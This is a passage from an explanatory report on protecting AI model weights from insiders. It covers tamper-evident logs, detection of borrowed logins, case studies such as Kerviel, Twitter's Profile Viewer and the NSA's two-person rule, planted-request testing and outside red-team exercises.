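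The company then put Sharp on the team that was repairing the damage. In January 2021, while on that team, he posed as an outside hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million. The company refused, and he published some of the files.

Sharp had hidden his home internet address behind a VPN, but an outage at his home exposed it, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, from the same office. The company was lucky that this happened. The FBI searched his home that March, and in May 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

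Sharp could cast suspicion on his coworkers without their logins because he could edit the names. The software should fill in the identity field from the login and never accept text from the user. A lab should also bar anyone who had access to the affected system from the investigation until somebody has ruled them out.

### Protecting the log from its administrators

From SL2 upwards, RAND's lists require logs that accept new entries but no edits. One way to do this is write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting an entry before a set date. The drawback is that mistakes can't be removed before then either. If somebody types a password into the username field, it stays in the log, so the owner has to change the password.

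A chain of digests, in which each log entry stores the digest of the entry before it, can reveal tampering. If someone changes entry 500, its digest no longer matches the copy in entry 501. An administrator with enough access could recalculate every digest from entry 500 onwards, so the log service should also send its latest digest to a separate system, say once an hour. The administrator can then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without creating a mismatch. The lab also needs a second copy of the log, because the chain can't restore the original entries.

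Separating log administration from every other power, as with a training run, would have helped at Ubiquiti, where a senior developer could both download data and hide the downloads. Nobody outside the log team should be able to change log settings. Within the team, two people should have to approve any deletion, any change to how long entries are kept, and any change to what the systems record. Their screen should show the effect in plain words, such as "Delete audit records after 1 day instead of 730", which few approvers would accept without asking why.

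Somebody might also stop a machine from sending its entries to the protected storage. Each machine should therefore send a short signal every minute, even when nothing is happening. If five minutes pass without one, the security team gets an alert. Most of these alerts will come from crashed machines, but somebody has to repair those anyway.

### Signs of a borrowed login

Because a borrower can copy only part of the owner's normal pattern, software can look for facts that don't fit together. If someone's badge opens a door in San Francisco at 9 a.m. and their account logs in from London three hours later, one person could have done both only by traveling about 8,600 kilometers at roughly three times the speed of an airliner. Google's location signal was supposed to catch this kind of mismatch when Ding's badge and laptop were on different continents.

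Every such sign also has innocent explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| One account is active in two places | A VPN makes a connection appear to come from another city |
| Someone logs in at an office desk without a badge entry | A colleague held the door open |
| A key appears on another person's laptop | The owner's laptop is being repaired |
| An account is active while its owner is on leave | The owner is checking on a training run |
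| Requester and approver use the same device | They are sitting together to fix a fault |
| A colleague's account opens a file minutes after the lab refused somebody access to it | The colleague took over the task |

A lab can remove some of these explanations by changing its rules. If nobody may use the requester's device to approve a request, the software can reject any such approval, and no analyst has to judge whether the two people had a good reason. Analysts still have to judge the other signs, so the number of alerts becomes a problem.

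### Fifty borrowed logins in half a million sessions

Suppose again that 50 of a lab's 500,000 sessions in a year involve a borrowed login. A detector that flags 90% of those sessions and 1% of the legitimate ones would produce 45 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be correct.

One analyst could handle the workload, but it would be heavy. Spread over 250 working days, the alerts would come to about 20 a day, and at 20 minutes each they would fill most of the analyst's day. The analyst would also have to stay attentive through about 111 false alarms for each real loan. Approvers face the same problem with harmless requests.

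Requiring a second, independent sign removes most false alerts. If that sign has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, 36 correct alerts and 50 false ones remain. The analyst now sees about one alert every three days, and more than 40% of alerts are correct. But the lab misses 14 of the 50 loans instead of 5.

| Condition for an alert | Borrowed sessions | Legitimate sessions | Alerts that are right |
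|---|---|---|---|
| First sign alone | 45 | 5,000 | 0.9% |
| Both signs, if independent | 36 | 50 | 42% |
| Both signs, if the second also appears in 20% of the first one's false alarms | 36 | 1,000 | 3.5% |

The last row shows the problem with signs that share a cause. When a researcher works from a hotel, the account appears in an unusual place and there is no badge entry, both for the same harmless reason. A better pair would be an unusual device and an unusual action, such as a person's first large copy. Before paying for a second detector, a lab should check how often it agrees with the first on sessions that turned out to be harmless.

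For alerts with only one sign, software can send the account's owner a message asking, "Was this you?" In a company of 1,000 people, that comes to about five messages per person a year. The owner will probably say no if somebody stole the login but yes if they lent it, so this doesn't work well against lending. For approvers' accounts, the lab can instead have an analyst read every alert. If 10,000 of the sessions are approvals, the first detector raises only about 100 false alarms on them a year.

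All of these figures are invented, and a lab would struggle to find the real ones. Researchers often test detectors on artificial logs, such as those from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, because companies seldom share their own. They know where all the misuse in those logs is because it was planted. A lab knows only about the loans it has caught or people have admitted, so it can't tell whether its detector finds 90% of all loans or 30%. A vendor who quotes a sensitivity figure should explain how it counted the cases its product missed.

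### Twitter's Profile Viewer

Some misuse is so conspicuous that a simple rule would find it if someone checked the logs. Ali Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer at Twitter, where his job was to keep the website running. *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), an FBI agent's affidavit, alleges that he looked up private data on more than 6,000 users between May and November 2015 and passed some of it to a Saudi official. The users included prominent critics of the Saudi government. The data could include their email addresses, phone numbers and the IP addresses they connected from.

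Alzabarah allegedly used his own account and an internal tool called Profile Viewer. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have had "grandfathered" access to the tool, meaning he had kept a permission from before the rules changed. He did not need to look at individual accounts for his job.

He looked up about 5,500 of the users on Sunday, June 14, over roughly eleven and a half hours. That is about eight a minute, and Wu suggested that he might have used bulk searches. In July and August he continued to look up users while on approved leave in Saudi Arabia. A limit of 50 users a day, or an alert for anyone who opened the tool while on leave, would have flagged him without any model of normal behavior. A review of who still needed the tool could have prevented the searches.

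Twitter confronted Alzabarah on December 2, 2015, more than five months after the mass search. Wu doesn't explain how the company noticed. Alzabarah admitted looking at the data without authorization but said he did it out of curiosity. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia, where he was still believed to be in 2019, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. No court has tested the allegations against him. Twitter has since restricted user data to staff whose duties require it, which was the control most clearly needed in this case.

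### Seventy-four alerts about one trader

At the French bank Société Générale, staff received many alerts but dealt with them one at a time. In January 2008, Jérôme Kerviel, a trader there, secretly built up a €49 billion bet on stock indexes. The bank lost €4.9 billion overall when it discovered the bet and sold it.

Kerviel hid the risk by entering fictitious trades that seemed to balance the real ones, then canceling them before anyone had to confirm them. The bank's internal investigation, *Mission Green* (2008), found 947 of these trades. It also found 74 alerts about his activity, dating back to June 2006. Of these alerts, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked, and 10 had no established link. A press report, *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, gives the number of alerts as 93, but the bank's breakdown adds up to 74.

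Staff rarely broke their procedures, but these mostly required them to resolve discrepancies, and Kerviel always had an explanation or offered to correct the trade. On seven occasions he supported his story with forged emails. Staff did not systematically check whether he was telling the truth, and often didn't tell their superiors even when the sums were enormous. Managers who did hear about anomalies in April and May 2007 did not react, although his explanations made no sense.

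The alerts came from 11 kinds of check in several departments. Market-risk monitoring produced 25 of them, and a comparison of the traders' records with the accounts produced 13. Because Kerviel varied his methods, he seldom faced the same person repeatedly, so few people saw the pattern. Accountancy Age's *Rules widely flouted at SocGen* quotes a former risk auditor, Maxime Legrand, who said that the inspectors were junior staff without the standing to challenge traders. Legrand left in 2004, before the fraud began, but his complaint fits what happened later.

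In January 2008, staff calculating how much capital the bank needed questioned eight of Kerviel's trades. Over several days of emails and meetings, he changed his story and forged another document. Then a manager suggested calling the supposed trading partner, and the call showed that the trade was fictitious.

A lab can copy the phone call with fairly little work. Before closing an alert, an analyst should check the explanation given by the person it concerns against at least one fact from a source that person doesn't control. For an unusual checkpoint copy, that source could be the team that was supposed to receive the file. At an hour each, the 86 alerts a year in the two-sign example would take about 11 working days. The software should also group alerts by person, so that an analyst can see the explanations given for that person's earlier alerts.

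Investigators who already knew about the fraud counted only the alerts about Kerviel, so the figure of 74 doesn't measure how good the bank's alerts were. Staff at the time may have had hundreds of harmless alerts to deal with as well.

Société Générale found no sign that Kerviel had used another employee's ID without that person's knowledge. But a trading assistant from the division that was supposed to check on traders had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. The bank saw signs of collusion but couldn't question the assistant because of the criminal investigation, and it left the matter to the courts. It could tell from the entries whose ID had created a trade, but not what that person knew about it.

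### The recording device at OpenAI

Logs and cameras can also help when someone targets a conversation rather than a file. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the company determined that the device had been there since about September 28.

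Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, of planting the listening device. They charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. They have not alleged that Alfozan borrowed a colleague's badge or login, or stole model weights. OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, according to the Associated Press article *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

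Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and it had no camera when someone put the recorder there. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports, based on the court documents, that cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near the room on 10 days in September. The Associated Press reports about half a dozen occasions. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, and on October 5 the camera allegedly recorded Alfozan checking behind the television.

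According to Gioino, the documents allege that Alfozan used an AI chatbot account linked to his wife, whom the complaint does not charge, to get help building the recorder. That account reportedly shared identifiers and internet addresses with Alfozan's own chatbot account. Such evidence can help show who used an account when it is under someone else's name.

According to the documents, Alfozan also allegedly asked an internal AI assistant about the size of meeting rooms and where outside partners usually met, roughly six weeks before the discovery. Such questions can help investigators reconstruct a plan, but they would be a poor warning sign because anyone booking a meeting might ask them. Regular searches of the room and a lock that opened only for people with a reservation would have been more useful.

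Investigators could not recover or decrypt any files from the memory card, so nobody has shown that the device recorded a conversation. Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, and the trial is due to start in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). On November 24 a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports the defense's claim that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was over.

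### Privacy and whistleblowers

A log that can expose a thief can also show when people arrive, whom they work with, and what they ask an AI assistant late at night. If misused, it could become another Profile Viewer. The lab should therefore restrict and record searches of the log, as it does with access to the weights.

Analysts can do most of their work without names. The software can show them "person 17" and reveal the name only after a second analyst agrees that the alert warrants an investigation. This makes casual snooping harder, although analysts in a small team may still recognize a colleague from their tasks and working hours. The lab should also record that someone used an AI assistant, but withhold the text of the conversation from analysts unless they need it for an investigation.

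How long to keep entries is harder to decide, because investigators want them kept for years, while employees have good reason to want them deleted within weeks. One compromise is to keep records about weights and approvals for two years, but delete badge records and camera footage after 90 days unless an investigation needs them. Google would still have had its footage of Ding's badge under that rule, because it looked within about a month. The CIA took about a year to notice its loss, so any badge records and footage from the time of the loss would already have been deleted.

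Logs pose a particular risk to whistleblowers, because an employee who copies a safety report for a regulator can look exactly like a thief. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, but a report isn't anonymous if a manager can look up who opened the reporting page. The lab should run the reporting channel on an outside system and keep no record of visits to it. Any search for a named employee, or for everyone who read a particular document, should need approval from someone outside the management line that the document might embarrass.

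Sharp's case complicates this. After the FBI searched his home, he posed as a whistleblower and gave journalists a false account of the breach, and the company's share price fell by about 20%. Raising a concern still isn't grounds for suspicion. A lab should investigate a suspicious download the same way whether or not the person has raised a concern, and have someone independent assess the concern itself.

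Intrusive monitoring can also weaken security by making staff less willing to talk to the security team. In the earlier example with 50 credential holders, if resentment cut the share of people who report a request after refusing it from 30% to 10%, a dishonest requester's chance of borrowing a login would nearly triple. A new detector would have to catch many loans to make up for that. A lab should therefore tell staff what the detector records and who can see it before switching it on.

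## Testing whether the controls hold

Logs show how people used the controls, but not what somebody could have done by going around them, so a lab has to test this by trying to bypass them. The NSA told Congress that it had nearly finished tightening its security after Edward Snowden's leak, but auditors then found that some of the measures it considered finished were incomplete.

### The NSA's two-person rule

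Snowden took about 1.5 million documents, partly with a colleague's credentials. In June 2013 the NSA began a program that grew to 40 measures against insiders. One was two-person access to the data centers and machine rooms where it keeps its servers. The agency's director wanted all 40 done by June 2015, and that month the NSA told the Senate and House intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

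Congress ordered an independent check, and the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported the results in *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The auditors picked the seven measures they thought mattered most. They visited NSA headquarters, its Texas site, its Utah data center and a laboratory at North Carolina State University, where they read policies and logs, interviewed staff and tried to get into server racks. The report was secret until June 2017, when the inspector general released a redacted version in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, according to Government Executive (2017).

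| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Tiered levels of access for administrators | In place |
| Count administrators and remove privileges they don't need | In place |
| Two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly in place, with some high-risk users left out |
| Software to monitor privileged users | Not fully in place |
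| Fewer privileged users | Not achieved |
| Fewer people allowed to move data on removable media | Not achieved |

Staff followed a consistent process for deciding who could enter the server rooms, but the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found unlocked racks and other unsecured equipment inside at three of the four sites. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys and didn't sufficiently oversee people once they were in the room. A second person at the door adds little if either person can then open any rack while the other is busy. A lab makes the same mistake when it carefully approves someone to join a group and then lets them read every checkpoint the group can reach.

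The auditors also asked how many privileged users the NSA had before and after its cuts. Officials couldn't say, because they had kept the original list by hand in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. The agency had revoked some users' privileges and made them reapply, and the total number of privileged users then rose steadily. The NSA may still have cut the number of system administrators, as FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported.

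Something similar happened with removable media. The list of people allowed to use them had become corrupted in the months before the leak, so officials made everybody apply again. They compared the number of applications with an old estimate they couldn't support, called the difference a reduction, and marked the measure complete. The number of approved people grew for the next 12 months.

The auditors blamed the lack of a strategy defining what "complete" meant. A senior technology official told them the agency had been more concerned with taking action than with assessing specific risks. In some cases, staff wrote the internal report on a measure after declaring it complete.

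The NSA replied that it had acted under great urgency and that no plan could eliminate insider risk. It considered its progress "a good news story". The auditors accepted that the agency had reduced some of the risk, but didn't change their findings.

Urgency is a reasonable excuse for 2013, but it becomes less convincing with time. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) listed two-person access to data centers and equipment rooms among the rules that sites were not properly implementing. The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), which covers the period to March 2022, repeats the line almost nine years after the program began. Neither report gives the number of sites at fault, so many may have been complying. By then, 677 of the inspector general's recommendations of all kinds were still open, 32 of them for more than five years.

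A lab can avoid some problems by deciding how it will test a control before building it. Each finding also needs a named owner and a deadline, and someone other than the owner should repeat the test before the lab closes the finding.

### Start from the weights

It is better to test an approval rule by listing every way to read, copy or replace the weights, then trying each one. Checking that the approval tool requires a second person tests only one of those routes.

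The lab can test whether one person can copy model weights alone by using a dummy checkpoint, a file of random numbers with the same size, location and permissions as a real one. If somebody manages to copy it alone, the lab has found a flaw in its controls without exposing a real model.

| Route | Test with the dummy checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Approved copying tool | A researcher requests a copy and nobody approves it |
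| Backups | A backup administrator tries to restore it alone |
| Service accounts | The account's owner tries to read it through the account |
| Other clusters, laptops and partners' systems | The security team searches for copies that aren't on the official list |
| Emergency access | The on-call engineer uses it in a drill, and the team checks that the alert arrives |
| The approval rule itself | An administrator tries to switch it off alone on a test system |

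A thief needs only one route that doesn't require a second person, so the result isn't a score out of 100. RAND similarly notes that stray copies can undo otherwise comprehensive security. If a lab has 20 routes and each has an independent 95% chance of requiring a second person, the chance that all of them do is 36%. Testing 20 routes might take 20 person-days, with two engineers spending half a day on each route. The lab should repeat the test whenever it adds a cluster or changes its storage.

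The lab should check who is using the accounts. Alerts can't show how common borrowed logins are, but a random sample can give a rough estimate. An analyst could take 100 approvals from the past three months, compare each login with the approver's badge and laptop records, and ask the approver whether they remember the request. At 15 minutes each, that would take 25 hours. The sample would expose widespread lending, but it would probably miss a practice that affects one approval in 1,000, or an account owner who logged in at a colleague's desk as a favor.

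Every quarter, the lab also needs to count its shared accounts, the people with standing permission to reach the weights, and the uses of emergency access. The NSA's experience suggests taking the first count directly from the access system before any clean-up, and saving the query so that an auditor can run it again. The count a year later matters more than the count the day after the clean-up, when people are still waiting to get their permissions back.

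### Planted requests

None of these tests shows whether approvers read what they approve. For that, the lab can send them improper requests and see what happens.

A planted request should look like ordinary work with one thing wrong. For example, the ticket might cite an evaluation that ended last week, or the destination might not match the stated purpose. Some requests should be easy to catch and others hard, because a lab that plants only obvious ones won't learn whether its approvers catch subtle problems.

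The preparation needs care:

- A lawyer checks employment and privacy law in every country where approvers work, and a senior person outside the approvers' management line authorizes the program in writing.
- Each request points to a dummy file, and the software blocks the action even if somebody approves it.
- Two people register each test in advance, in a list that requesters and approvers can't see. Otherwise a thief could claim afterwards that a real request had been a test.
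- Managers don't see individual results, and nobody loses pay or promotion for failing.

Approvers who fear punishment for failing a test can easily protect themselves by refusing anything slightly unusual. They may also warn each other when a test is under way. Asking someone who approved a bad request what they saw on the screen is more useful than punishing them. If the destination appeared as a string of random characters, the lab should change the screen so that the destination is readable.

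The lab should record whether approvers report bad requests as well as whether they refuse them, since reporting matters as much here as it does for borrowed logins. If approvers let through 5% of bad requests and never report the rest, a thief has about an even chance of getting one approved within 14 attempts. If they report 30% of the requests they refuse, and a report ends the attempts, the thief's chance is about 15% even with unlimited attempts.

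Testing lending directly, by having somebody ask colleagues for their logins, would usually be a mistake. The test exploits friendships, and staff who are tricked may become less willing to talk to the security team. The random sample gives some of the same information with much less harm.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a lab plants 60 requests and its approvers refuse all of them. The true approval rate could still be about 5%. At that rate, the chance of 60 refusals in a row is 0.95 to the 60th power, or 4.6%. Statisticians usually reject a hypothesis if the result had less than a 5% chance of occurring under it, so they would rule out approval rates much above 5% but not lower ones.

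If approvers let none of the test requests through, 3 divided by the number of tests is roughly the highest approval rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence. This limit is 5% after 60 tests and 1% after 300. The table shows the limit when approvers let a few through.

| Bad requests approved | Out of 60 | Out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12% | 2.6% |

In the earlier example of a lab with 20 approvers and 400 requests a day, 300 tests a year would be manageable. Each approver would get 15, a little more than one a month. Reviewing all 300 at three minutes each would take 15 hours, and writing them at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours.

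An average failure rate can hide one careless approver. If one of 20 approvers accepts every request and the others accept none, a test that sends three requests to each produces three approvals out of 60. The average is 5%, but every request that goes to the careless approver succeeds. The lab should therefore check whether failures cluster around particular approvers. One person's clean record is weak evidence, though, because an approver who refuses 15 requests out of 15 could still have an acceptance rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence.

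The 5% limit also holds only if approvers treat a planted request like any other. People who expect a test are more careful, and they may learn to recognize the tester's style. If approvers recognize half of the 60 planted requests and always refuse those, only the other 30 test how they handle ordinary requests, and the limit after a clean result rises to about 10%.

A lab should announce the testing program once, run it permanently at unpredictable times, and ignore the first few months of results. Keeping the program secret would be unfair, and the secret wouldn't last long. If approvers stay alert all year because they expect a test, their alertness is real. If a lab tests only in the week before an audit, it will measure a level of care that disappears the week after.

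### An outside team that starts inside

A lab's own staff tend to test the routes they already know about, so RAND requires outside testing, though the requirement varies a lot between security levels. At SL2, an accredited outside organization must review the system and try to break in before the lab can consider it secure. Because SL2 doesn't cover insiders, the lab could pass without giving the testers an employee's account.

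At SL3, RAND asks for an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team must test insider threats and pay particular attention to the weights and authentication. SL3 also includes attempts to enter the building. SL4 adds automated and manual attempts to take the weights.

A useful exercise would start by giving the testing team an ordinary researcher's account and laptop. If the team makes no progress, the lab lends it an approver's login as well, and later the permissions of an administrator of the approval system. At each stage, the lab should record how much of the dummy checkpoint the team copied, when the first alert reached a person, and whose name appeared in the log. If a limit on outgoing data makes the copy take 31 hours, as in the earlier example, an alert after two hours leaves plenty of time to stop it, but an alert after 40 hours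 arrives when the copy is already complete.

Hiring a team to test the controls creates new insiders. Each member needs their own named account that expires, and the lab should check afterwards that the team has left no tools or access behind.

Delaney and colleagues argue that claims about access controls are strongest when a developer regularly attacks its own controls, since controls can fail in ways nobody foresaw. They also want a developer to update its report to regulators within 14 days if its argument for safety no longer holds. A badly failed insider test would seem to require such an update.

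### What outsiders can judge

Most people outside a lab never see these results. They have to rely on four kinds of document.

| Document | What it can show | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | What the lab promises and whom it counts as an insider | Whether staff keep the promise |
| Risk report | The lab's own view of its safeguards and remaining risks | Details about insiders |
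| Certification | An assessor checked a list of controls on stated systems | Whether those systems include the training cluster |
| Independent audit | What somebody tested and found | Whatever the lab or the auditor redacts |

New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical to California's SB 53. Both require developers to publish and follow plans, but Delaney and colleagues point out that neither sets a minimum standard for those plans.

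A certification's standard may not cover multi-party controls. RAND's SL4 includes the "High" level of FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services. FedRAMP takes its controls from NIST's catalog, in which dual authorization is optional, so a buyer who wants a two-person rule has to ask for dual authorization specifically.

Labs have good reasons to keep details private. Delaney and colleagues would send details about insiders only to regulators, and they note that companies rarely publish break-in test results either. RAND agrees that a lab can't responsibly share everything about its security.

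But RAND also warns that when a company's security affects the public, one team's idiosyncratic view can have consequences far beyond the company. Its staff may sincerely believe that a control works when it does not. The NSA's officials reported to committees that could see classified material, and the committees still received a list of completed measures that included unfinished ones. Confidential reporting avoids the danger of publication, but the reports can still be wrong, so a regulator also needs the right to send somebody to test the controls.

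Publishing an audit may not help much either if it is heavily redacted. In the public version of the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017), a follow-up to the first audit, almost every finding is blacked out. Readers can see that the auditors wanted the NSA to authenticate every device on its network and to test periodically that its monitoring tools were running, but not how many devices or tools had failed. An intelligence agency can probably justify such redactions, but a company selling a product to the public has a weaker case.

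Secrecy also protects less against insiders than against strangers. Everyone with access to the weights already knows that a colleague must approve each copy, and roughly who the approvers are, so they learn nothing if the lab publishes that rule. But they may not know which behavior triggers an alert or when the next planted request will arrive, and the lab should keep those details secret.

A lab could publish how many test requests it planted last year and how many its approvers let through. It could also name its outside testers and give the date of its last insider exercise and the number of findings still open after a year. A high approval rate might tempt a thief, so the lab could fix the problem first and publish the figure later. Delaney and colleagues advise labs to explain any omissions, because readers otherwise can't tell whether the lab withheld something deliberately or never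 checked it.

### Claims and the evidence they need

| Claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| "Two people approve every copy of the weights" | A list of all routes, and the result of trying each one alone |
| "Our approvers check each request" | The number of planted requests, how many approvers accepted or reported, and some past examples |
| "Staff don't share logins" | A count of shared accounts, and a random sample of approvals compared with badge and device records |
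| "We have cut the number of people with access" | Dated counts from the access system before the cut, just after it and a year later |
| "We rarely use emergency access" | Every use in the past year, with the reviewer's conclusion |
| "We are protected against insiders" | The lab's definition of an insider, and a test by an outside team that started with an employee's access |
| "Independent auditors have checked our security" | Who they were, which systems they tested, whether they tried the controls or only read the policies, and which findings are still open |
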